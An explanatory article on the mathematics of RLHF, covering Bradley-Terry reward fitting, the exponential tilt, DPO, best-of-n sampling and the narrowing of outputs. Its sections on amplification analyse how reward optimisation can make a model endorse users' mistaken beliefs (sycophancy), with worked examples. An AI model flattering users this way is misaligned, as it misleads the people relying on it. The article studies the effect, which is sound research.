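# Reward-tilted policies and the validity of learned preference models

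## From pairwise judgements to a reweighted language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for steering a language model towards responses that people prefer. Developers first train the model on a very large corpus to give a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response. The model is called a *policy* when it is viewed as a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt.

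A model that predicts its corpus well can still be a poor assistant, because the corpus contains mistakes. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a misconception that half of people share. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers. RLHF aims to move probability from worse responses to better ones that the model can already produce.

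The usual procedure has two stages. First, judges compare responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a *reward model* to the judges' choices. This is a learned function that gives each prompt-response pair a single score. Developers then optimise the policy against that score, starting from the *base policy*, written π0, which many papers call the reference policy. The base policy is the model before any reward optimisation, usually after some training on examples of good answers.

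The judges do not have to be people. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) lists expert raters, AI feedback and automatic task verifiers as other sources of comparisons. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, October 2026) describes optimisation against AI judges and other cheap stand-ins as common practice, because human preferences cost too much to collect at scale.

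### Fitting a score to comparisons

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the pipeline to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried asking people for numerical scores, but people struggled to give consistent fine-grained ones. Comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks, so the researchers showed labellers four continuations of a text and asked for the best one. There was still a lot of disagreement. On two of the tasks, the researchers themselves picked the same continuation about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

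A model of such data therefore has to predict how often judges choose one response over another, rather than a fixed winner. That frequency, for a given prompt, is the *preference probability*. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the preference probability depends only on the difference between two scores:

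P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a preference probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The same scheme covers Ziegler and colleagues' four-way choices. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its score, which reduces to the formula above when there are two options.

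Fitting the reward model means finding scores under which the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Write yw for the response that the judge chose and yl for the one that lost. The training loss is the negative log-likelihood,

loss = −average of log σ(r(x, yw) − r(x, yl)),

taken over all comparisons in the data. A comparison costs 0.13 if the scores put the chosen response ahead by 2, costs 0.69 if they tie, and costs 2.13 if they put it behind by 2. Zhao describes the fit as logistic regression on score differences, which is all it is, except that a large neural network computes the scores. Developers often make that network from a copy of the language model, with an added final layer that outputs one number.

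The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of every response to a prompt does not change it. A score of 5 therefore has no meaning by itself, and scores for different prompts are not comparable without a further convention. The formula also assumes that some set of scores can reproduce real preference probabilities.

### The objective and its optimum

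Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the policy with the highest expected reward under a reward model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or spreads it over several if they tie. This happens even when the reward is perfectly accurate. A further problem is that the reward model was trained on responses typical of the base policy, so it may score unfamiliar ones inaccurately.

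Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from π0. The measure of movement is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback-Leibler),

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π0(y)),

with the sum running over all responses to the prompt. It is the average, over responses that the new policy produces, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become. It equals zero when the two policies agree and is positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The objective for each prompt is then

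J(π) = (expected reward under π) − (1/λ) KL(π‖π0).

The number λ is the *tilt strength*. The larger it is, the smaller the penalty for moving away from the original language model. Notation varies between papers. Rafailov and colleagues write β for 1/λ, while Dandapanthula and colleagues write β for λ itself, so a large β means weak optimisation in the first paper and strong optimisation in the second.

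This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes a few lines. Multiply J by λ and put both terms under one sum:

λJ(π) = −Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π0(y) exp(λ r(y))) ].

The denominator inside the logarithm is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to 1. Let Z = Σ π0(y) exp(λ r(y)) be its total, and divide by it to get

πλ(y) = π0(y) exp(λ r(y)) / Z.

Substituting πλ back in gives

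λJ(π) = log Z − KL(π‖πλ).

The policy π appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so πλ is the unique best policy. It is the *exponential tilt* of the base policy, obtained by multiplying each response's original probability by exp(λ r) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Korbak and colleagues and, more recently, *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) give the same argument, while Zhao derives the formula with Lagrange multipliers. Korbak and colleagues also interpret it as Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and exp(λ r) as the weight of the evidence.

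For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under the base policy and scores 0, 1 and 2 from the reward model. At λ = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and multiplying the probabilities by them gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing these products by their sum, 2.15, gives the second row below.

| Tilt strength λ | First response | Second response | Third response | Expected reward | KL from base (nats) |
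|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 1.85 | 1.69 |

The tilt scores higher than both the base policy and a policy that always returns the third response. Always returning the third response earns a reward of 2 but diverges from the base policy by 2.30 nats. At λ = 1, its objective is therefore 2 − 2.30 = −0.30, compared with 0.50 for the base policy and 0.77 for the tilt. At λ = 3, the penalty is a third as large, so always returning the third response scores 1.23, only slightly below the tilt's 1.28.

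Doubling every reward has the same effect on the tilt as doubling λ, so a value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues fixed the scale by giving the reward a variance of 1 on samples from the base policy. They used λ = 10 for summaries of news articles and about 33 for summaries of Reddit posts. If two responses differ in reward by 1, the exact optimum at λ = 10 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by e^10, or about 22,000, which is a much stronger tilt than in the toy example.

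*Best-of-n* tilts the outputs in a similar direction without any training. It draws n responses from the base policy and returns the one with the highest reward, so every query requires n generations.

The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces its history. In statistical physics it is the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, with reward corresponding to negative energy and 1/λ to temperature. In control theory, Kappen arrived at it in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, when they studied systems with a KL penalty on steering. Ziebart derived a version for reinforcement learning in 2010. On Dymetman's account, researchers tuning language models then largely rediscovered the formula. The KL penalty itself, however, came from earlier work. Ziegler and colleagues took it from Jaques and colleagues, who had used it in 2017 to fine-tune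 models that generate sequences.

### How close training comes to the optimum

Nobody can compute πλ directly for a real model, because Z is a sum over every possible text. The standard approach is reinforcement learning, most often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters in small steps. In the usual implementation, as described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model's score is applied once, at the end of the response, while the KL penalty is applied to each token according to how much more likely the new policy makes it than the original model does.

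There are several reasons to expect the trained policy to differ from the tilt. The network may be unable to represent the tilt, as Korbak and colleagues note. Training may also stop too soon. Ziegler and colleagues measured this shortfall in an experiment with a known reward, a classifier that scored text for positive sentiment. They estimated the reward of the exact tilt by sampling many continuations from the base policy and reweighting them, then compared it with the reward PPO achieved. PPO was still well short after two million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, but further training closed most of the gap. The check worked only at modest KL divergences, because a stronger tilt depends on responses too rare to appear in a sample.

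Rafailov and colleagues provide a second piece of evidence, also from a sentiment task with a known reward. Even with direct access to the true reward, PPO earned less reward than another method at the same KL divergence. No policy can earn more than the reward-tilted policy at the same divergence, so the PPO runs cannot have reached the optimum. The other method was their own, so the size of the shortfall may partly reflect how well they tuned PPO, but the result is consistent with Ziegler's.

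Practice also departs from the stated objective. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted λ during some runs to hit a chosen divergence, 6 nats for one writing task and 10 for another. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a threshold, and there is no particular reason to expect a run that stops early to end exactly on the tilt. Dandapanthula and colleagues call the exponential tilt a "simplifying assumption" about what training produces. That description seems right, since the tilt is the optimum of the stated objective and a trained model only approximates it. Researchers can rarely check how close the approximation is.

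### Training without a separate reward model

The formula for the tilt also runs backwards. If a policy is the optimum for some reward, one can recover the reward from the policy by taking logarithms:

r(x, y) = (1/λ) log(πλ(y) / π0(y)) + (1/λ) log Z(x).

In the three-response example at λ = 1, the tilt multiplies the probability of the third response by 3.43 and that of the first by 0.464. The ratio of those factors is 7.39, and its logarithm is 2, the difference between the two rewards. The term with Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in any comparison between them.

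Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimisation (DPO) on this cancellation. They put the recovered reward into the Bradley-Terry formula, which leaves a loss that mentions only policies:

loss = −average of log σ( (1/λ) [ log(π(yw) / π0(yw)) − log(π(yl) / π0(yl)) ] ).

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the base policy, and gives the most weight to pairs that the current policy orders wrongly. It needs the recorded comparisons and the probabilities that the current and base policies assign to those responses, but no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's output beat the human-written summary about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting.

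DPO does without a separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, and its ideal result is still the exponential tilt. If the comparisons favour the wrong thing, the policy learns to favour it too. For most purposes, a DPO-trained model raises the same issues as one trained in two stages, with reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning.

Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it. Choosing the target raises two questions. The first is how the tilt changes the outputs for a given reward and λ: which responses become more likely, which nearly vanish, and how far the whole distribution moves. The answers are mathematical and do not depend on where the scores came from. The second is whether the reward deserves to be followed, that is, whether scores fitted to pairwise choices rank responses in the order that the judges, or the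 eventual users, would endorse. If the judges in the example had liked the third response only for its confident tone, the policy at λ = 3 would still return it 86% of the time.

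## How reweighting by reward moves the outputs: exact results

For a given reward and λ, the effect of the exponential tilt on any measurable property of the outputs can be worked out by algebra, whether or not the reward is any good. Let g be the property of interest. It can be a number, such as a response's length in words, or a yes/no property, such as whether the response agrees with the user, in which case its average is a frequency. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive how the average of g changes. They want to explain sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief, but their results hold for any bounded g.

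### The effect of a little more tilt

Consider one response first. The logarithm of its probability under the tilt is

log πλ(y) = log π0(y) + λ r(y) − log Z.

As λ increases, the middle term changes at the rate r(y). The last term changes too. Differentiating Z = Σ π0(y) exp(λ r(y)) and dividing by Z gives Σ πλ(y) r(y), which is the mean reward under the current policy. So the log-probability of a response changes at the rate

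r(y) − (mean reward under πλ).

A response gains probability while its reward is above the current mean reward, and loses probability once the mean rises above its reward. In the earlier example of three responses, with base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, the mean starts at 0.5, so the second response gains at first. Its probability peaks at 38% near λ = 0.9, where the mean reaches 1, and falls to 13% by λ = 3. A decent answer with a fixed score can therefore become more common under mild optimisation, then rare as optimisation gets stronger.

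The average of g is a sum over responses, so its slope follows directly:

slope of E[g] in λ = Σ g(y) πλ(y) [r(y) − mean reward] = Cov(g, r) under πλ.

The covariance is positive when responses with more of g tend to have higher rewards, and negative when they tend to have lower ones. It is taken over the tilted policy's outputs, which change with λ, so a covariance measured on the base policy's outputs gives only the initial direction of change.

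When g = r, the covariance is the variance of the reward, which is never negative, so the mean reward never falls as λ grows. In the three-response example, the variance is 0.45 under the base policy, 0.62 at λ = 1 and 0.16 at λ = 3, so the mean reward rises quickly at first and then levels off as it approaches its maximum of 2. The mean of any quantity that increases with the reward also never falls. Other quantities have no such guarantee in general, so a property that developers care about but that the reward tracks only loosely can rise or fall.

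Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling*, put this monotonicity to use in an image generator. For each prompt they look for the smallest λ at which the mean reward reaches a chosen target, so that prompts the generator already handles well get little reweighting. They add that the resulting tilt is the closest distribution to the base model, in KL divergence, among all those that reach the target. The identity that produced the tilt in the first place also proves this. For any policy π, it can be rearranged as

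KL(π‖π0) = λ E_π[r] − log Z + KL(π‖πλ).

If π earns at least as much reward as πλ, the first term on the right is at least as large for π as for πλ. The last term is zero for πλ and nonnegative for π. So π is at least as far from the base policy as πλ is.

Differentiating the same identity at π = πλ shows that the KL divergence grows with λ at a rate of λ times the variance of the reward. Near λ = 0, more tilt therefore adds almost no divergence, while the reward is already rising at a nonzero rate. This is why a mild tilt looks so favorable on plots of reward against divergence.

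### From a small step to any tilt strength

A slope describes a small change, and developers often apply a large one. The exact change is almost as simple. The average of g under the tilt is the base policy's average of g exp(λ r), divided by Z, and Z is the base policy's average of exp(λ r). Subtracting the base average of g leaves

E[g] under πλ − E[g] under π0 = Cov(g, exp(λ r)) / Z,

where the covariance is now under the base policy. This is the first theorem of Shapira and colleagues. For the second response in the running example at λ = 1, the covariance is 0.169 and Z is 2.15, and the ratio of 0.079 takes its probability from 30% to 38%.

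The formula needs only samples from the base policy and their scores, so in principle anyone can predict the effect of a tilt without training anything. But at large λ, a few very high-scoring responses supply most of the average of exp(λ r), and a modest sample may contain none of them. The same problem limited Ziegler and colleagues' check of PPO.

When λ is small, exp(λ r) is close to 1 + λ r, so the change in the average of g is close to λ times the covariance of g and r under the base policy. By the second theorem, if this covariance is positive when averaged over a set of prompts, then for some λ0 > 0, every tilt with 0 < λ ≤ λ0 raises the average of g over that set. The average of g can still fall on individual prompts. The theorem also gives no value for λ0, which is a real limitation, as the example below shows.

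For a yes/no behaviour the result takes its most useful form. Let p be the behaviour's frequency under the base policy. Let m1 be the average of exp(λ r) over the base policy's responses that have the behaviour, and m0 the same average over those that lack it. (Statisticians call such averages exponential moments.) The tilt gives the first group a total weight of p m1 and the second a total weight of (1 − p) m0, so

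odds of the behaviour under πλ = (p / (1 − p)) × (m1 / m0).

The behaviour becomes more common exactly when m1 exceeds m0. At small λ, this condition reduces to comparing the two groups' mean rewards.

The frequency changes by p(1 − p)(m1 − m0)/Z. Shapira and colleagues point out that p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base policy almost always behaves one way, and conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is effectively safe from amplification. The odds formula suggests a more limited conclusion. If 1% of the base policy's answers agree with a false belief, a moment ratio of 2.3 raises agreement only to 2.3%, but a ratio of 40 raises it to 29%. Confidence protects against a mild tilt, but the ratio can grow exponentially with λ.

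### A behaviour that first falls and then rises

Suppose that half of the base policy's responses to a prompt agree with the user's mistaken belief and half correct it. Every correcting response has a reward of 0. Among the agreeing responses, 90% are clumsy and have a reward of −1, while 10% are charming and have a reward of 3. The correcting group has m0 = 1 at every λ, so the moment ratio is

m1 / m0 = 0.9 exp(−λ) + 0.1 exp(3λ).

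| Tilt strength λ | Moment ratio | Correcting (reward 0) | Clumsy agreement (reward −1) | Charming agreement (reward 3) | All agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50.0% | 45.0% | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 52.1% | 38.4% | 9.5% | 47.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 50.1% | 27.4% | 22.5% | 49.9% |
| 1 | 2.34 | 29.9% | 9.9% | 60.1% | 70.1% |
| 2 | 40.5 | 2.4% | 0.3% | 97.3% | 97.6% |

The mean reward of agreement is −0.6, against 0 for correction, so a mild tilt reduces agreement, but only slightly, because the charming responses are already gaining probability while the clumsy ones lose it. Agreement reaches its lowest point near λ = 0.27, returns to its starting level near λ = 0.51, and then comes to dominate. The mean reward rises throughout, so someone tracking only the reward would not notice the reversal.

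Shapira and colleagues construct the reverse case, in which the undesirable behaviour always has a reward of 1, while the alternative usually has a reward of 0 and occasionally a much larger one. A weak tilt makes the undesirable behaviour more likely, and a strong one makes it less likely. Subtracting 1 from all their rewards, choosing suitable numbers and swapping the labels gives the table above. A weak tilt favours the group with the higher average reward, and a sufficiently strong one favours whichever group contains the highest-scoring responses, so strong optimisation is not inherently biased towards bad behaviour.

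In the example, the reward has a standard deviation of 0.9 under the base policy, and the reversal is complete by λ = 0.51. Ziegler and colleagues used a much larger λ, 10 or more, on a reward of similar spread. At that strength, the mean rewards of two groups are poor evidence about which will win, unless the rewards within each group are tightly bunched. Trained policies may stop well short of the exact tilt, as theirs did, so the mean gap could still be a fair guide in practice. The theorem doesn't cover that case, so it has to be tested by experiment.

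### Best-of-n as a reweighting

Best-of-n draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. It has no λ, but it also amounts to multiplying each response's probability by a factor that increases with its reward.

The factor depends on the *reward quantile* U(y), the share of the base policy's responses whose reward is no higher than that of y. A response at the 90th percentile has U = 0.9. Assume for now that no two responses tie and that each one is individually very unlikely. A given draw wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability U^(n−1). Any of the n draws can be the winner, so the policy's probabilities are

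π0(y) × n U(y)^(n−1).

With n = 16, a response at the very top becomes 16 times as likely, one at the 90th percentile 3.3 times as likely, and the median response about 2,000 times less likely. This reweighting describes the procedure exactly, whereas a trained policy only approximates the exponential tilt.

The average of U^(n−1) under the base policy is 1/n, because U is evenly spread between 0 and 1. The same subtraction as before then gives the third theorem of Shapira and colleagues:

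E[g] under best-of-n − E[g] under π0 = n Cov(g, U^(n−1)),

again with the covariance under the base policy. A yes/no behaviour becomes more common exactly when the average of U^(n−1) is higher among responses that have it than among those that lack it. For n = 2 this comes down to something very simple. The behaviour gains if a random response that has it outscores a random response that lacks it more than half of the time.

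In the example of clumsy and charming agreement, an agreeing response outscores a correcting one only 10% of the time, so best-of-2 cuts agreement from 50% to 30%. (Ties within each group do not affect which group wins.) Best-of-4 cuts it to 23%. Agreement then rises to 56% at n = 16 and 96% at n = 64, because larger samples are more likely to include a charming response. Agreement also falls and then rises under the exponential tilt, but the initial drop is much deeper under best-of-n, which uses only the ranking and so gives charming responses no extra weight for beating a correction by 3 points.

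### Win rate and divergence

One of the two usual measures of how hard best-of-n optimises is its *win rate*, the probability that its output has a higher reward than a fresh draw from the base policy. This comparison involves n + 1 draws, n for best-of-n and one for its opponent. Each draw is equally likely to have the highest reward, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1), which is 94% for n = 16.

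The second is the KL divergence from the base policy, which is the average of log(n U^(n−1)) over the outputs of best-of-n. Under that policy log U averages −1/n, and the result is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

or 1.84 nats for n = 16. Neither formula mentions the reward or the prompt. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so going far by this route is expensive. To reach the 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for, best-of-n would by this formula need about 1,100 and about 60,000 draws per query.

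*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that the KL formula is only an upper bound when the possible outputs are discrete, as texts are, though researchers have often treated it as exact for language models. The paper's simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse output with probability 1/2^n. As n grows, the probability of the better output rises from 1/2 towards 1, so it at most doubles and the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and grows without limit.

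The reason is clear if we picture the base policy as drawing a number uniformly between 0 and 1. The possible responses divide this interval into segments, arranged in order of increasing reward, each as long as the response's probability. The policy outputs the response whose segment contains the number. Best-of-n draws n numbers and keeps the largest, and the formula gives the exact KL divergence of that number's distribution from the uniform distribution. But different numbers in one segment give the same text, and merging outcomes can never increase a KL divergence, so the divergence between the distributions of texts is at most the formula's value. The exact probability of each response under best-of-n is F^n − G^n, where F is the total length of the segments up to and including that response and G is the total length before it.

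The formula can overstate the divergence when some responses have a high base probability. If no response has a base probability above δ, the overstatement is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and responses no more likely than one in 100,000, that is under 0.005 nats, so the formula is nearly exact. Essays easily meet this condition, but short factual answers may not. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, and found that on questions such as the capital of France the formula was loose even at n of about 20. They chose these prompts by hand, and one of the two rewards was the model's own log-probability, which widens the gap by making the most likely answer win. The other reward favoured short responses and produced a similar pattern. Once n is large enough for the highest-reward response to appear in nearly every set of n samples, the true divergence levels off at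 the logarithm of one over that response's base probability.

The win-rate formula is also an upper bound, for the related reason that best-of-n and its opponent can return the same text. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate in the two-output example approaches only 75%. This error is far less serious, because the shortfall never exceeds half of δ(n − 1) and cannot grow without limit. In published comparisons of alignment methods, plots that used the KL formula placed best-of-n too far from the base policy, so its true trade-off between reward and divergence is at least as good as those plots show.

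### How good the trade-off is

In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) ask how far best-of-n falls short of the highest win rate any policy could achieve at the same KL divergence.

A policy's win rate against the base policy is simply the average quantile U of its outputs. Maximising the win rate at a given divergence is therefore the usual KL-penalised problem with U in place of r, and the solution is an exponential tilt by quantile,

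π0(y) exp(c U(y)) / Z,

for some constant c. This policy and best-of-n differ only in the shape of the weight, exp(cU) against U^(n−1). Both concentrate on quantiles near 1, and the difference in performance turns out to be tiny. Solving the formulas that Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch derive gives the following values.

| n | KL of best-of-n (nats) | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate at that KL |
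|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.12% | 94.13% |

The gap is widest at n = 2, where it is still under one percentage point. The calculation assumes that rewards are continuous, the same assumption that makes the KL formula exact. In a model with only three possible outputs, Beirami and colleagues also find that best-of-n and the tilt by quantile achieve almost the same win rate at each level of divergence, although they produce visibly different distributions.

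Drawing until a response clears a fixed reward threshold gives a lower win rate than best-of-n at the same divergence. If a share w of the base policy's responses clears the threshold, this method has a divergence of log(1/w) and a win rate of 1 − w/2. At the 1.84 nats of best-of-16, it accepts the top 16% of responses and wins 92% of the time, about two points less than best-of-16. But it needs only about six draws on average instead of sixteen, so the better choice depends on whether computation or divergence is more tightly limited.

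Best-of-n is near-optimal by a narrow criterion, the win rate achieved at a given KL divergence from the base model. The same reward selects the outputs and determines the win rate, so the win rate doesn't reflect errors in the reward. The KL divergence is at best a rough measure of side effects, because policies at the same divergence can differ from the base model in quite different ways. Gui and colleagues saw this when they tuned a small language model on dialogue and summarisation, using an off-the-shelf reward model as the standard of quality. Versions tuned with direct preference optimisation or a closely related method nearly doubled the average response length, at win rates comparable to those of a model trained to imitate best-of-n. The estimated KL divergence barely reflected this increase in length.

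### What each method takes from the reward

Adding the same constant to every reward on a prompt doesn't change either method's output distribution. In the exponential tilt, the constant multiplies every weight by the same factor, and dividing by Z cancels that factor. In best-of-n, the constant doesn't change the order of the candidates. So it doesn't matter that a Bradley-Terry fit leaves this constant undetermined, even if it differs from prompt to prompt.

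Stretching the rewards has the same effect on the tilt as raising λ. With a single λ for all prompts, the tilt therefore moves the policy furthest on prompts where the rewards are widely spread. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, wide gaps mean that judges choose consistently, and it seems reasonable to optimise harder where they do. But if the spread comes from a quirk of the reward model, the extra optimisation is arbitrary. The spread doesn't affect best-of-n, which in the continuous case has the same win rate and divergence on every prompt.

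Best-of-n depends only on how the reward ranks the responses. Any transformation of the reward that preserves the order, such as taking its exponential or squashing it into the range from 0 to 1, leaves the outputs unchanged. The exponential tilt also depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards. In the agreement example, lowering the reward of charming agreement from 3 to 0.5 preserves the order, so best-of-n is unaffected at every n. Under the tilt, however, agreement now returns to its starting level at about λ = 4.6 instead of λ = 0.51. If the same reward is raised to 20, the mean reward of agreement becomes 1.1, so the tilt increases agreement at every λ, while best-of-2 still cuts it to 30%.

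Whether best-of-n or the exponential tilt is more appropriate depends on whether the gaps between rewards carry information. Gui and colleagues argue that preference judgements usually determine a reward only up to an increasing transformation. On that view, an average reward has no definite meaning and the win rate is the natural goal. Their argument assumes that the better response always wins a comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better response wins only some of the time, and how often it wins determines the gap. The exponential tilt therefore relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption more heavily than best-of-n does. A fitted reward that gets the order right but the gaps wrong doesn't affect best-of-n, but it can change which responses the tilt shifts probability towards.

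Neither method can produce a response to which the base policy gives zero probability, since multiplying zero by any weight leaves zero. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation amplifies a bias but does not create it. This restriction matters in practice for best-of-n, because its weight never exceeds n and so it can make a behaviour at most n times as common. It matters little in practice for the exponential tilt, because a language model gives nearly every text some probability and the tilt's weights grow exponentially with reward. Suppose one response has a base probability of one in a million and a reward 2 higher than that of every other response. Best-of-16 returns it about 16 times in a million queries. The exact tilt at λ = 10 multiplies its odds by e^20, or about 485 million, and returns it more than 99% of the time.

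## Why reweighting narrows the range of outputs

Take two responses to the same prompt and divide one's tilted probability by the other's. The constant Z cancels, and taking logarithms gives

log(πλ(y1) / πλ(y2)) = log(π0(y1) / π0(y2)) + λ [r(y1) − r(y2)].

After tilting, the log-odds between two responses equal their log-odds under the base policy plus λ times the difference in their rewards. No other response affects them. Either term can leave the policy with little variety, because a large λ turns a small reward difference into a very large probability ratio, and the tilt carries over any imbalance in the base policy.

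### From a majority to near-unanimity

Suppose a prompt asks for a drink to try, and judges prefer "coffee" to "tea" 70% of the time. In a Bradley-Terry fit, the reward gap is log(0.7/0.3) = log(7/3) ≈ 0.85. If the base policy gives the two answers equal probability, the odds of "coffee" over "tea" after tilting are (7/3)^λ.

| Tilt strength λ | Coffee | Tea |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.4% | 39.6% |
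| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

At λ = 1 the policy reproduces the judges' split, and at any higher λ it exaggerates the majority. The reward model in this example is exactly right, so better preference data would not help. (The values of λ assume that nobody has rescaled the fitted scores. Ziegler and colleagues did rescale theirs, so their λ of 10 is not directly comparable.)

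In current practice, λ can be much larger. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe λ = 1,000 as a common setting. At that value, if two responses were equally likely before reweighting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward one about 10^43 times as likely as the other. *Mode collapse* usually refers to a policy's tendency to keep returning one response, or a few, when many would be acceptable.

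Even with a KL penalty, reweighting can make some responses so improbable that no user will ever see them. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every response that the base policy could produce. This seems to contradict the claim that reweighting narrows the range of outputs, but the proof is correct and consistent with that claim, since a nonzero probability can be as small as 10^−43.

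A mild tilt can widen the range of outputs. Entropy, the average of −log π(y) over a policy's outputs, is a standard measure of variety. In the earlier example with base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, entropy rises from 0.90 nats under the base policy to 1.09 at λ = 1, just below the maximum of 1.10 for three responses. It then falls to 0.45 at λ = 3. Entropy rises at first because the response with the highest reward is the rarest under the base policy, so a mild tilt makes the probabilities more even. A stronger tilt concentrates probability on that response.

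### What the base policy contributes

When two responses have the same reward, the second term of the formula is zero, so their odds stay at the base value for every λ. If judges are evenly split between coffee and tea but the base policy recommends coffee nine times as often as tea, the tilted policy also recommends coffee nine times as often, whether λ is 1 or 1,000.

A rarer response can become as likely as a more common one only if its reward is higher, and the two are equally likely when λ equals the base log-odds divided by the reward gap. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the more common of two good responses had a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one a reward of 1. Their base log-probabilities differed by 1.9, so they should be equally likely at λ = 1.9/0.25 = 7.6. Trained policies switched from one response to the other between λ = 6.7 and λ = 10. By the formula, the odds between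 the two stay within 3 to 1 only when λ is between about 3 and 12.

The same algebra suggests a remedy. GX-Chen and colleagues pick one good response z as an anchor and change the reward of every response above a quality threshold to

r(z) + (1/λ) log(π0(z) / π0(y)).

The rarer a response is under the base policy, the larger its bonus. Under the tilt, the bonus exactly cancels the rarity, so all responses above the threshold become equally likely. The result depends heavily on the threshold, since any strange text that scores well enough gets a very large bonus.

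So far the tilt has preserved the base policy's imbalance between equally good responses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that in practice training makes it worse, because judges like text that feels familiar. They model the learned reward as

r(y) = (true quality of y) + α log π0(y) + (a term that depends only on the prompt),

where α measures the taste for typical text and the base policy's log-probability stands in for typicality. Putting this reward into the tilt gives

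πλ(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(λ × true quality) × exp(λα log π0(y)) = π0(y)^(1 + λα) exp(λ × true quality).

The base policy is now raised to the power 1 + λα, which is above one whenever α is positive. Between two responses of equal quality, base odds of 3 to 1 become 3^(1 + λα) to 1. Even a slight preference for typical responses would therefore break ties on tasks such as joke writing, where many answers are about equally good.

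To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, the more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using probabilities from GLM 4.5.

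The positive sign is convincing, but these values can't go straight into the exponent because the fit used log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If "per token" means an average, as it normally does, then for two responses of 100 tokens the matching α is about 0.006. At λ = 10 the exponent would be 1.06 instead of 6.7, and odds of 3 to 1 would become 3.2 to 1 instead of about 1,600 to 1. Equally correct responses can also differ in quality. A clearly organised answer may be both more typical and more helpful, in which case part of α reflects good judgement.

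### Preference collapse and preference matching

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call it *preference collapse* when a policy virtually disregards minority preferences. They trace it to the base policy, so on their account it can happen even at λ = 1. Suppose judges still prefer coffee 70% of the time but the base policy favours tea by 99 to 1. At λ = 1 the odds of coffee are (7/3)/99, and the tilted policy recommends it 2.3% of the time. Raising λ to 6.4 would restore the 70/30 split for this pair, but other pairs would need other values.

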